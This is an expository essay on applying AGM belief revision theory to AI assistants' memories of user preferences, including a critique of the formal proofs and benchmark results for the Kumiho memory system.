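# Belief revision principles for updating an assistant's memory of user preferences

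## What a preference memory is and what belief revision theory says about changing it

A preference memory is the stored record of what a user wants, which an AI assistant consults in later conversations. Belief revision theory, a branch of logic that took its present form in 1985, sets conditions on how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives. The two developed separately, but both involve deciding what to do with existing information when people change their minds, make exceptions, correct mistakes or take things back.

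ChatGPT's memory is one such record. It began in April 2024 as a list of "saved memories", short notes that the model wrote during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process that composes the memory from past chats without waiting for a cue, and in 2026 it began rolling out a much stronger version. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced that version, lists three forms a preference can take. Some preferences are instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"). Others are personal tastes or constraints, such as OpenAI's own example, "I'm vegetarian". The rest are implicit. For example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco has not asked for local recommendations but presumably wants them.

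A bare note of a preference doesn't record how sure the assistant should be of it, where it applies or whether it is still true. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory whose records include this information. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, a scope (the situations in which it applies) and a status (active, superseded or retracted). In one example, an order of oat milk has the scope "this delivery only", so that the assistant does not treat it as a lasting preference.

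Suppose the memory contains "I'm vegetarian" and a new message comes in. If the user writes "I like quiet restaurants", the assistant can simply add it, because it conflicts with nothing in the record. "I've started eating fish" contradicts part of what being vegetarian implies, so the assistant has to override something and work out how much. "Forget what I told you about my diet" is a retraction, which removes information without replacing it. But "I'll have the salmon tonight" could be an override or a one-off exception that should leave the record unchanged, so somebody has to interpret it first. Belief revision theory starts after that step, with a definite sentence to add or remove.

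### Expansion, contraction and revision

The theory grew out of both computer science and philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. Computer scientists needed procedures for changing databases, and philosophers, notably Isaac Levi in the 1970s, wanted to know how a rational person should change a belief. The two lines of work came together in a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM model its name. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, so the theory comes partly from work on norms rather than beliefs.

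The AGM model represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from it. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. A belief set therefore includes many sentences that nobody would bother to think. For example, an assistant that believes the user is vegetarian also believes, in this sense, that the user is vegetarian or plays the piano. Levi defended this idealisation by saying that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it has worked out.

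Three operations change a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, and whatever else must go so that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old sentences to stay consistent.

Absorbing a statement corresponds to expansion, retracting one to contraction, and overriding one to revision. Expansion is safe only when the new statement doesn't conflict with what the assistant already believes. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an assistant that expanded "the user eats no fish" by "the user eats fish" would be committed to every sentence in the language, including that the user is allergic to water. Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation, so after contracting by "the user eats no fish", the assistant has no view on whether the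 user eats fish. Even removing the belief may be more than the user asked for. Lu and colleagues mark a claim as retracted when the user has told the assistant to stop using it, which restricts its use without making it false. An assistant could go on believing such a claim without mentioning it, which none of the three operations describes.

Contraction and expansion are enough to define revision, by what logicians call the Levi identity:

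K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Revising by p means contracting by its negation, ¬p, and then expanding by p. Once ¬p no longer follows from the remaining beliefs, adding p cannot produce a contradiction. For the assistant, this means removing "eats no fish" and then adding "eats fish". Adding the new preference is trivial, so nearly all the difficulty of overriding an old one is in choosing what to remove.

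### The eight postulates for revision

So far contraction and revision have been defined only by what they should achieve, and many procedures would fit those definitions. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson stated conditions that any acceptable procedure should meet, called the AGM postulates. There are eight for revision. In the table, p and q are any sentences, ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is a member of", ∉ means "is not a member of", and A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B.

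| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent always accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent ends up with nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. |
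| Consistency | If p is consistent, K ∗ p is consistent | The result contains no contradiction unless the new sentence is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Two sentences with the same meaning lead to the same result, whatever their wording. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by two sentences at once yields nothing beyond what comes of revising by the first and then adding the second. |
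| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If the second sentence fits with the result of revising by the first, revising by both at once yields everything the two steps yield. |

The first six are the basic postulates, and the last two, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, are supplementary. The supplementary postulates apply, for example, when a user puts two facts into one message. The assistant should reach the same conclusions whether it takes in the whole message at once or takes in the first half and then adds the second, as long as the second half is consistent with the updated memory.

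*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) explains that the postulates assume the new information is correct beyond any doubt, while the old beliefs may be mistaken or out of date. The postulates have three aims, in order of priority: to accept the new information, to avoid contradiction, and to keep as much of the old beliefs as possible. The assumption fails when an assistant mishears the user or takes a joke for a preference, and the postulates then give priority to the wrong sentence.

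Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, argues that people who break the belief revision postulates are not counterexamples to the theory, because it describes rational revision and those people are being irrational. That is a fair reply about forgetful humans, but it is weaker for software that exists to serve somebody. A postulate that reliably led to bad recommendations would be a poor standard for such software, even if it defined rationality well.

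### A vegetarian starts eating fish

To illustrate the postulates, suppose a user has said "I'm vegetarian", which the assistant takes to mean they eat neither meat nor fish. Let m mean "eats meat" and f mean "eats fish", with fish not counting as meat. Each can be true or false, which gives four possible situations. The assistant ranks these by plausibility, with 0 for the most plausible.

| Situation | Rank |
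|---|---|
| Eats neither | 0 |
| Eats fish only | 1 |
| Eats meat only | 2 |
| Eats both | 2 |

This is a plausibility ranking, which orders possible situations from most to least plausible. It determines both what the agent believes now and what it will believe after a revision. The agent currently believes whatever is true in every situation of rank 0. Only one situation has rank 0 here, so K = Cn({¬m, ¬f}). The higher ranks are guesses about how the assistant might be wrong. If this user does eat something from the forbidden list, it is most likely fish alone.

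Camargo reads such numbers as degrees of conviction. An agent holds a belief to degree x if the belief is true in every situation of rank x or lower. By that measure, the assistant is surer that the user eats no meat than that the user eats no fish, because "eats no meat" is true at ranks 0 and 1, while "eats no fish" fails at rank 1.

Then the user says "I've started eating fish". Revising by f keeps only the lowest-ranked of the situations in which f is true. Of the two such situations, "fish only" has rank 1 and "both" has rank 2, so revision keeps "fish only". The new belief set is K ∗ f = Cn({¬m, f}), which means that the user eats fish but no meat.

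The Levi identity gives the same answer in two steps. Contracting by ¬f adds the most plausible situation in which the user eats fish to the one already believed. The two situations are now "neither" and "fish only", which agree that the user eats no meat but differ on fish. Adding f then rules out "neither", leaving "fish only".

Four of the postulates are easy to check on this result. Closure holds because the new belief set consists of everything true in the fish-only situation, and whatever follows from truths about a situation is also true in it. Success holds because f is true in that situation. Consistency holds because no possible situation makes a contradiction true. Extensionality holds here because the equivalent statement "it's no longer the case that I don't eat fish" would have led to the same two candidate situations and the same choice between them.

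Inclusion and Vacuity also hold in this case, but only trivially. K contains ¬f, so K + f is contradictory and therefore the whole language, which includes every set of sentences. Vacuity doesn't apply, because it covers only cases where K does not contain ¬f. When the new sentence doesn't conflict with the record, as with "I like quiet restaurants", Vacuity does apply, and revision just absorbs the sentence. The record contains nothing about restaurants, so each of the four situations splits into a quiet version and a noisy version with the same rank. Revising by the new sentence keeps the quiet version of "neither" and drops the noisy one. The assistant has learned about restaurants and is exactly as sure as before about fish and meat.

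To check Superexpansion and Subexpansion, take ¬m as the second sentence. Revising by "I eat fish now, but still no meat" leaves "fish only" as the sole candidate. Revising by f and then adding ¬m gives the same belief set, because K ∗ f already contains ¬m. If the second sentence were m, (K ∗ f) + m would be contradictory, so Superexpansion would hold trivially and Subexpansion would not apply. Any other second sentence is either true or false in the fish-only situation, so it falls into one of these two cases.

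Suppose the vegetarian had instead said "I'm eating meat again". "Meat only" and "both" tie at rank 2, so the assistant keeps both possibilities. It now believes that the user eats meat and has no view on whether they eat fish. It has lost the belief "eats no fish", which was in K, even though the user said nothing against it. The postulates permit this. Vacuity would have protected the old belief only if the new sentence had conflicted with nothing in K, but it conflicted with ¬m. "Keep as much as possible" therefore means keeping as much as the ranking allows, which is not the same as keeping the largest number of sentences.

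### What the ranking decides

The example meets all eight postulates for a general reason. Falakh and colleagues restate a theorem by Katsuno and Mendelzon, which covers propositional logic with finitely many basic sentences. Write ‖p‖ for the set of situations in which p is true. A revision operator meets the postulates exactly when every belief state comes with a ranking ≤ such that, for every p,

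‖K ∗ p‖ = min(‖p‖, ≤)

That is, revising by p always means picking the most plausible situations in which p is true. The ranking must compare any two situations, though ties are allowed, and its lowest rank must contain exactly the situations compatible with K. Belief states with the same meaning must also have the same ranking. Only the order matters for a single revision, so ranks of 0, 1, 50 and 50 would have given the same answers about fish. Adam Grove had reached a similar picture in 1988, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as concentric spheres around the situations the agent believes possible. Revision moves outward to the smallest sphere that contains a situation where p is true.

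Conversely, every ranking of this kind yields an operator that meets all eight postulates, so the postulates alone cannot determine what the assistant should conclude about meat when it learns that the user eats fish. If we swap two ranks in the example, so that "both" has rank 1 and "fish only" has rank 2, the assistant concludes that the user eats meat too, perhaps on the theory that people who give up vegetarianism give it up altogether. If we instead put everything except "neither" at rank 1, the assistant no longer has any view on whether the user eats meat.

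So an assistant that meets all eight postulates may still offer this user a steak. The ranking prevents this, and it has to come from knowledge of how people's diets usually change, from the user's earlier remarks, or from asking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field for people who want to build such systems, counts this among the gaps between theory and practice. The theory needs such a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users or data.

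### Belief sets and belief bases

A preference memory is closer to a belief base than to a belief set. A belief base is a finite list of explicitly stored sentences that is not closed under logical consequence. Anything else the assistant believes is derived from those sentences and is lost if the sentences that support it are removed. No assistant stores a belief set because, as Falakh and colleagues note, it would be infinite except in extremely simple cases.

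Two belief bases can imply the same belief set and still respond differently to new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first, together with the belief that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

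The same thing can happen with dietary notes. Suppose one assistant has stored "no meat" and "no fish" on separate lines. When it learns that the user eats fish, it can drop the second line and keep the first. Another assistant has stored the single line "eats neither meat nor fish". If it can only keep or delete whole lines, it has to delete this one, because the line implies "no fish". It then knows that the user eats fish but nothing about whether they eat meat, although both assistants started with the same information. The phrasing of a note therefore affects what survives the next change. This is surprising given Extensionality's ban on wording effects, though the ban strictly covers only the wording of the new sentence. With belief sets, the wording of the old sentences cannot matter either, because equivalent belief sets are identical. A theorist who prefers belief sets can still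 represent the difference between the two assistants, but has to put it into the ranking.

Belief bases have the clear advantage of remaining usable when they contain a contradiction. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, but there are many inconsistent belief bases. Real memories need this tolerance for contradiction. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026), a news report, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the older saved memories often went stale and could contradict one another, with an example that includes a note about training for a marathon. A contradictory memory would imply everything if treated as a belief set, but as a belief base it is a list with a mistake that someone can find and fix.

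To revise by a new sentence p, the Levi identity first removes ¬p and then adds p. With a belief base, the assistant can also reverse the order by adding p, tolerating the contradiction for a while, and then removing ¬p. This doesn't work with belief sets, because all contradictory belief sets are identical, so adding p first would erase what distinguished the original set from others.

Some builders have chosen belief bases with the postulates explicitly in mind. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) proves that a simplified formal model of the memory system Kumiho meets all the basic postulates except Closure, which a finite list would not be expected to meet. It leaves open whether the model meets Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

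### The assistant's belief and the user's preference

A user's preference can change without the assistant's belief about it changing, and vice versa. If a user began eating fish a year ago but first mentions it today, the assistant's belief changes a year after the diet did. If a user says "you misunderstood, I never minded fish," the assistant's belief changes even though the diet hasn't.

Lu and colleagues build the distinction into their formal picture. Let z_t be the user's actual preferences at interaction t, which the assistant never sees directly, and o_t what it does see: a statement, a choice, a correction. The assistant's belief b_t gives a probability to each possible state of the user's preferences, and it changes as follows:

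b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

The term p(z_t | z_{t−1}) describes how preferences shift from one interaction to the next. The term p(o_t | z_t) describes how likely the user is to say or do what the assistant just observed if their preferences are z_t. The formula thus separates change in the user from evidence about the user. Lu and colleagues offer it as a way of thinking about memory. HabitusMem does not calculate it and relies on a trained language model to write the records.

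AGM revision belongs on the belief side of this divide. Camargo points out that the theory deals only with an agent's beliefs about the world, not with its beliefs about its own beliefs. For an assistant, the user's tastes are part of the world, so it can revise by the sentence "the user eats fish". The revised belief set, K ∗ f, contains that sentence but leaves out "the user told me so on Tuesday", which is the kind of detail an evidence field keeps. Treating "I've started eating fish" as revision is also a simplification. Revision assumes that the agent has learned more about an unchanged world, but this user is reporting a change, for which the theory has a separate operation called update.

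A formal model can also represent changes in the preferences themselves. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* distinguishes several meanings of "preference change" and concentrates on preferences that change because of a newly learned fact. For example, a diner might go off tuna after reading about overfishing. The diner's preference has then changed, but an assistant's notes may not be updated until much later.

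*Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper on memory in AI agents, distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour. An outdated or wrongly scoped note can steer a recommendation without any sign visible to the user. Getting the stored belief right is therefore necessary for good service, but not sufficient.

There are four positions on how to manage such a record. The first is that preference memories should satisfy the AGM postulates. The second is that preferences need their own rules. The third is to keep every statement and resolve conflicts when the assistant reads the memory, and the fourth is to let a language model rewrite the user's profile. They differ on four questions: whether the latest statement should always win, how far a change should spread to other stored preferences, how to handle a sequence of changes (the subject of the Darwiche-Pearl postulates),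 and what must be removed when a user retracts a statement. On the last question, the most disputed AGM postulate is Recovery, under which removing a sentence and adding it back restores all the original beliefs.

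## The case for holding preference memories to the AGM postulates

Builders of a preference memory need a way to tell when it has gone wrong. They can collect conversations, ask the assistant questions about them and have somebody grade the answers. People who want preference memories to meet the AGM postulates would rather settle much of this in advance. A builder can write down a postulate before any code exists and say what would go wrong if the memory broke it. If a user says "I like quiet restaurants" and the note about being vegetarian disappears, the builder can tell that the memory has broken Vacuity without having anyone grade a restaurant recommendation.

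| Postulate | What happens when a memory breaks it |
|---|---|
| Success | The user reports eating fish, and the assistant goes on believing otherwise. |
| Inclusion | The user reports eating fish, and the assistant also stores a love of sushi that nobody mentioned. |
| Vacuity | The user mentions quiet restaurants, and the assistant forgets that they are vegetarian. |
| Consistency | The memory holds "eats fish" and "eats no fish" together. |
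| Extensionality | "I eat fish" and "it's not true that I don't eat fish" leave different records. |
| Core-Retainment | The user withdraws a seat preference, and the assistant also forgets a nut allergy. |

Core-Retainment restricts contraction by letting an agent remove a stored sentence only if it helped to imply the sentence that the agent is giving up. It is not one of the AGM postulates, but comes from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who adapted the AGM theory to belief bases.

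Scores also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) graded one set of answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with both a strict measure of word overlap and a generous language-model judge. The two scores differed by 27.5 points, so either one reported alone reflects the choice of grader as much as the quality of the memory.

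A computer can check a proof that a revision procedure satisfies a postulate. *reviser* is an open-source library in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It accepts a revision procedure only if the procedure comes with proofs of Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Consistency. Its standard procedure revises a list of sentences by deleting the negation of the new sentence, if the list contains it, and adding the new sentence at the end. The proofs cover every possible list and every possible new sentence, which no set of test conversations could do. Researchers in neighbouring fields also use the postulates as a standard for evaluation. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend them to groups of agents to evaluate other researchers' frameworks for reasoning about what each agent believes.

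The four postulates are too weak on their own, because a bad memory can satisfy them. *reviser* gives the example of a second procedure that meets all four but throws away the entire list whenever the new sentence conflicts with anything in it. An assistant that used this procedure, with the notes "eats no fish" and "allergic to nuts", would forget the allergy on learning that its user eats fish. Core-Retainment prevents this. The allergy never helped to imply "eats no fish", so no contraction may discard it along with that note. Supporters of the position should therefore want Hansson's conditions as well as the AGM ones. Kumiho is the most developed attempt to provide both in a memory for AI agents.

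### How Kumiho stores a preference

Park took the parts of Kumiho's design from software that film and game studios use to track versions of their files, and only afterwards compared the result with belief revision theory. Park counts this order in the design's favour, because choices made for practical reasons turned out to match conditions that logicians had studied for forty years.

An item in Kumiho is a named topic, such as "color-pref". Each item has a series of unchangeable snapshots called revisions. A tag is a label, such as "current", that points to one revision and can be moved to another. Typed links connect the revisions. A "supersedes" link runs from a new revision to the one it replaces, and a "depends on" link runs from a conclusion to something it is based on.

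The assistant believes whatever the tagged revisions contain. If τ(t) is the revision to which tag t points, and φ(r) is the set of facts in revision r, the belief base is

B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(t)), taken over all tags t.

Changing a belief therefore means moving pointers. To revise a belief, Kumiho creates a revision with the new content, adds a "supersedes" link to the old one and moves the tag. To contract by a fact, it removes every tag that points to a revision containing that fact, or marks the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary search. Neither operation erases anything, so an operator can check what the assistant believed last Tuesday and undo a mistaken change by moving a tag back. This addresses a long-standing criticism, reported in the survey *From Doyle to AGM*, that an AGM belief set cannot itself record where a belief came from, or whether the agent was told it or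 derived it.

In Park's worked example, the item "color-pref" contains "warm tones", and the item "palette" contains "earth-tone palette" and has a "depends on" link to "color-pref". The user then says, "Actually, I prefer cool tones now." Kumiho creates a second revision of "color-pref" that contains "cool tones", links it to the first and moves the "current" tag to it. "Warm tones" is still in the graph but no longer in the belief base. Kumiho then follows the dependency links and flags the palette because it depends on a superseded preference, but leaves the agent to decide whether to change it.

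That is how most people would want a memory to behave. The harder question is whether the postulates have anything to do with it.

### What the proofs and the scores cover

Park's proofs cover seven postulates: the five basic ones other than Closure, and Hansson's Core-Retainment and Relevance. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from experience, cites Kumiho as showing that such guarantees are feasible for agent memory.

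Park argues for Superexpansion and Subexpansion in the cases the paper considers, but says this is not a proof. A proof would need a ranking of beliefs by how readily the agent should give them up. Park considers basing the ranking on how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, or a confidence score from a language model, but none of these suits every belief. Park suggests that recency suits preferences, while the ranking of a technical fact, such as a port number, should depend on its evidence. Park conjectures that a ranking with different criteria for different types of belief would work, but leaves the proof for later. Until then, how the agent splits up a message containing two facts could affect what Kumiho records.

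Park also tested the running software against the seven postulates in 49 scenarios. Each scenario starts from an empty graph, stores some beliefs, revises or contracts them, and checks the outcome. Some are deliberately awkward, such as ten quick revisions of one item or two items named "color" and "colour". Kumiho passed all 49, which is good evidence that the software does what its designer intended in those situations. It is much weaker evidence that the postulates hold in general, because they cover all situations and could fail in one that wasn't tested.

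The choice of scenarios matters too. Park gives a pass rate for each postulate but not the number of scenarios that test it. Schefren does publish these counts for *Atlas*, an open-source memory modelled on Kumiho that also passes every scenario in its own suite of 49. Twelve of those scenarios test Success and nine test Core-Retainment, but only one tests Vacuity, so a perfect score on that suite is almost no evidence that a system satisfies Vacuity. Kumiho's suite may have a different balance.

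The result most relevant to users is Kumiho's score on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of 401 cases. In each case, someone makes a remark in a long conversation, and the system should recall it when a later message relates to it in different words. In one, Joanna gives up sugar because it makes her sluggish, and the later message is about indulging in new desserts. Kumiho answered 374 of the 401 correctly, or 93.3%. The best published competitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro given the whole conversation, scored 45.7%. The LoCoMo-Plus team repeated the test with Park's evaluation code and got a result in the mid-80s, still far ahead of the competition.

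Very little of this has to do with belief revision. When Kumiho stores a conversation, a language model also writes three to five imagined future situations in which the conversation would matter, and extracts a list of events with their consequences. In an earlier run on 200 cases, without these additions or a filter for loosely related memories, Kumiho scored 61.6%. So the largest known contribution comes from good indexing. The benchmark rewards finding an old remark and using it, and a memory could do that very well while breaking every postulate about conflict. GPT-4o-mini did the grading, and the postulates were meant to make this kind of score unnecessary. Park adds that language models helped to write the test cases, which may favour models of the same family.

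Park credits the belief revision design with one result, which is that Kumiho declined to answer 97.5% of 446 trick questions on the original LoCoMo. Park explains that the graph contains only what people discussed, so it gives the model no material for inventing an answer. But the scoring only checked for phrases of refusal, so an assistant with no memory that refused every question would have scored 100%.

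Park acknowledges that the LoCoMo questions never require the system to notice a contradiction or replace a belief, and that the 49 scenarios do not measure whether correct revision improves an assistant. Park says the critical missing evaluation is a benchmark that would do both, with answers that depend on correct revision. For now, the formal case for Kumiho rests on its proofs.

### Why "cool" does not contradict "warm"

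The proof of Vacuity fails on Park's own example. Park does not mention this problem, but it follows directly from the paper's definitions. The paper's public record lists only one version, from 18 March 2026, so there is no later correction.

The first problem is that "warm tones" and "cool tones" don't conflict in Park's logic. The logic represents each stored fact as a triple of item, field and value, such as ⟨color-pref, summary, "warm tones"⟩. It treats any two different triples as logically independent, so either can be true or false whatever the other is. Changing the value to "cool tones" produces a different triple, so both can be true at once.

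In its version for belief bases, Vacuity reads:

If p is consistent with B, then B ∪ {p} ⊆ B ∗ p.

Here B ∪ {p} is the old list plus the new sentence. Since "cool tones" is consistent with the two facts already stored, Vacuity requires the result to contain "warm tones", "earth-tone palette" and "cool tones". Kumiho's result omits "warm tones".

Park argues in the proof that no tag needs to move when there is no contradiction. But Park's definition of revision always moves the tag, without testing for contradiction. The postulates Park checks in the worked example include Success, Consistency and Inclusion, but not Vacuity. In a second example, from the deployed system, a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, and Park writes that Vacuity did not apply because the new belief contradicted the old one. The two beliefs contradict each other in ordinary English but not in the logic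 of the proofs, where Park's proof of Consistency depends on the claim that different triples can never contradict each other.

This is more than a slip in one example. A list of independent facts is always consistent, so Vacuity always applies when the new sentence is a single fact. Inclusion, in its version for belief bases, says that B ∗ p ⊆ B ∪ {p}. Putting the two together gives

B ∗ p = B ∪ {p}.

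The only procedure that meets both postulates in this logic adds every new fact and never drops an old one. The resulting memory is always consistent, because no list of facts in this logic can be inconsistent. Taken literally, Park's version of the postulates requires an assistant to keep believing both "warm tones" and "cool tones", which is what Kumiho is designed to avoid.

Applying the Levi identity also leaves both preferences on the list. No stored fact in Park's logic implies the negation of "cool tones", so contracting by that negation removes nothing before "cool tones" is added. Kumiho's direct revision gives a different result from this two-step method, although Park says the two are equivalent.

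The logic lacks a rule that a topic can have only one current value. With that rule, "warm tones" and "cool tones" would conflict, Vacuity would no longer apply, and Kumiho would be right to drop the old preference. Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things the logic cannot express.

Park defends the weak logic as a deliberate choice, arguing that agent memory is simple at the level of single facts because it mostly consists of storing, retrieving and replacing them. Park wants to connect a working architecture to belief revision theory, and considers a simple logic a responsible place to start. Richer logics can conflict with the AGM revision postulates. In 2005 Giorgos Flouris and colleagues proved that description logics, which computer scientists use to define hierarchies of concepts, cannot satisfy them. Park expects any step towards rules such as "one preference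 per topic" to run into similar problems.

The defence is reasonable for hierarchies of concepts, but this rule doesn't need anything as powerful as Park suggests. Park's full language already has "not" and "and", so it can state that "warm tones" and "cool tones" are not both true of "color-pref". The belief base cannot store that sentence, since it holds only single facts, but the sentence can be a background premise. If R is the set of all such sentences, one for each pair of values that exclude each other, then Cn(A ∪ R) can replace Cn(A). This is still ordinary propositional logic with some fixed extra premises. It keeps all five properties that Park says a logic needs for AGM theory to apply, including compactness and the deduction theorem.

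Adding the rule does force some decisions that Park could avoid with the weak logic. Kumiho lets an old revision keep a tag such as "initial", so that the assistant can say what the user first wanted. The belief base includes everything that any tag points to, so that old preference still counts as a belief. Under the new rule it would contradict the current preference and break Consistency, so the belief base would have to count "current" tags only. Contraction, which currently searches only for the exact fact to remove, would also need to find other facts that rule out the new one.

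The larger decision is which topics can have only one value. A person has one favourite colour at a time but may like both Thai and Ethiopian food. If the one-value rule covered "cuisines I like", a user who mentioned Ethiopian food would lose the note about Thai, which Vacuity should prevent. The AGM postulates can be applied only after someone has decided, for each topic, which statements conflict and which can be kept together.

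Still, supporters of the postulates can take some comfort from this. Using only the paper's definitions and a few lines of logic, a reader can find the fault, describe its consequences and propose a repair. A low benchmark score would not have shown so precisely where the fault lies.

### Unrelated facts in one revision

Park's proof of Core-Retainment also has a gap. Suppose one revision of a travel profile contains both "prefers window seats" and "allergic to nuts", and the user withdraws the seat preference. Kumiho removes the tag from the whole revision, which also removes the allergy from the belief base. Core-Retainment was supposed to prevent that loss.

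For this to satisfy Core-Retainment, there would have to be some set of stored facts that does not imply "prefers window seats" by itself but does once "allergic to nuts" is added. With independent facts no such set exists, because a list of facts implies a further one only if that fact is already on the list. Park concedes in the proof that adding "allergic to nuts" does not imply "prefers window seats", but argues that the two are sufficiently connected because they were in the same revision. That replaces Core-Retainment with a different postulate, one that allows a fact to be removed because it was stored next to something the user wanted removed. Core-Retainment is meant to rule out exactly that kind of accidental loss. The proof of Relevance has to make the same substitution, because the two postulates are equivalent as the paper states them. Hansson's original Relevance is stricter,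 so it fails here as well.

Kumiho already supports a simple repair, which is to store a single fact in each item. Withdrawing the seat preference then removes only that fact, and Core-Retainment holds. Park offers this as an option, though it makes the graph larger. By default, a revision can hold several facts, and when one of them changes, the agent has to copy the others into the new revision. If it fails to copy the allergy, the allergy disappears from current memory even though nobody asked to remove it. Park also considered having a language model merge the old and new contents, but deferred this because the result would depend on how the model interpreted a partial conflict, and no proof could cover it.

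Storing one fact per item does not help a memory satisfy Vacuity. Kumiho dropped "warm tones" even though it was the only fact in its revision.

### From speech to stored facts

Even if a builder made all these repairs, the guarantees would cover only facts already in the store. In Kumiho, the agent's language model follows a prompt to translate a user's words into stored memories. It picks a title, which becomes the item's name, writes a short summary, which becomes its content, and classifies the memory as a decision, a fact or one of a few other types. Park acknowledges that the formal analysis starts after this step and that the guarantees can be no better than the translation.

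Whether a new preference replaces an old one depends on the title the model files it under. If the model files "I prefer cool tones now" under "color-pref", the new preference replaces the old one. If it files the same sentence under a new title, say "design-colors", the assistant holds both preferences as current. Even a rule of one value per topic wouldn't help, because the memory now contains two topics. The second case satisfies every postulate, including Vacuity, yet leaves the assistant with two incompatible preferences. The opposite mistake is just as easy: a model that files Ethiopian food under the title it used for Thai food replaces a preference when it should have added one. Holding preference memories to the postulates was meant largely to determine whether a new statement is added or overrides an old one, but in Kumiho the model has often already determined this by choosing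 a title.

Exceptions can be hidden in the same way. Park considers a user who seems to prefer cool tones but has mentioned warm ones for the bedroom. Kumiho would store this as one revision with a carefully worded summary. The logic treats that summary as a single indivisible fact, so the postulates can't be used to distinguish the general preference from the exception. Extensionality guarantees that equivalent stored facts lead to equivalent results, but the user experiences only the remarks, and Park notes that the model may turn two equivalent remarks into different stored facts.

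Every formal guarantee arguably has a limit like this. Accounting software can ensure that the books balance, but not that a clerk typed the right amount. The comparison holds only partly, because the clerk doesn't also decide whether each payment cancels the last one, while a system that records preferences has to decide whether each new preference replaces an earlier one.

A builder can at least make the decision visible. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a memory called StateGraph, which first works out whether two statements are about the same thing and then sorts the pair into one of seven classes, including duplicate, update, explicit conflict, temporary exception and uncertain. Each statement has a scope, so "warm tones, but only in the bedroom" need not be lost in a summary. A builder can test this separate step with labelled examples, but somebody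 has to label "I'll have the salmon tonight" as an update or an exception. The postulates contain no rule for choosing between them, so the system still needs the human or model judge that they were supposed to replace, at an earlier stage.

A second limit concerns retrieval. Park's proofs cover the belief base, but the assistant acts on whatever its search returns. In the deployed example, the user's favourite colour was blue on 5 February and black from 7 February. A later search for "favorite color" returned both, with blue (4.70) scoring higher than black (3.27). By Park's definition, the blue revision should have been unreachable, because the only tag the example gives it had moved to the black one. It was probably returned because Kumiho's search filter excludes deprecated items, and revising an item does not deprecate it. Park reports the ranking as a current limitation and plans to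 make search favour recent revisions. In the example, the safeguard against using the wrong colour was an instruction in the agent's prompt to prefer the newest memory when two conflict, not any of the postulates.

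## The case that preferences need rules of their own

The AGM postulates describe an agent learning about a world that doesn't change, but users do change. They start drinking coffee, stop liking coriander and have children. They also often tell an assistant their preferences as comparisons ("I'd rather take the train than fly"), which constrain one another in ways that separate facts do not. People who think preferences need their own rules rely on one or both of these points. On their view, a memory could pass every test Park set for Kumiho and still follow rules that don't suit preferences.

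### Learning about a user and keeping up with one

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that no single set of postulates suits every application, because people change a database for different reasons. A clerk who raises Joe's salary by 5% is recording a change in the world rather than correcting the old figure, so the operation is an update, not a revision. They hold that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update.

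Suppose an assistant knows that its user drinks either coffee or tea in the morning, but not both. Let c mean "drinks coffee" and t mean "drinks tea". The two situations the assistant considers possible, "coffee only" and "tea only", have rank 0, while "both" and "neither" have rank 1.

The user now clarifies, "I drink coffee." Revision by c keeps the lowest-ranked situations in which c is true. "Coffee only" has rank 0 and "both" has rank 1, so revision keeps just "coffee only", and the assistant concludes that the user drinks no tea. Changing the higher ranks would make no difference, because the new sentence is consistent with the record and Vacuity already determines the answer.

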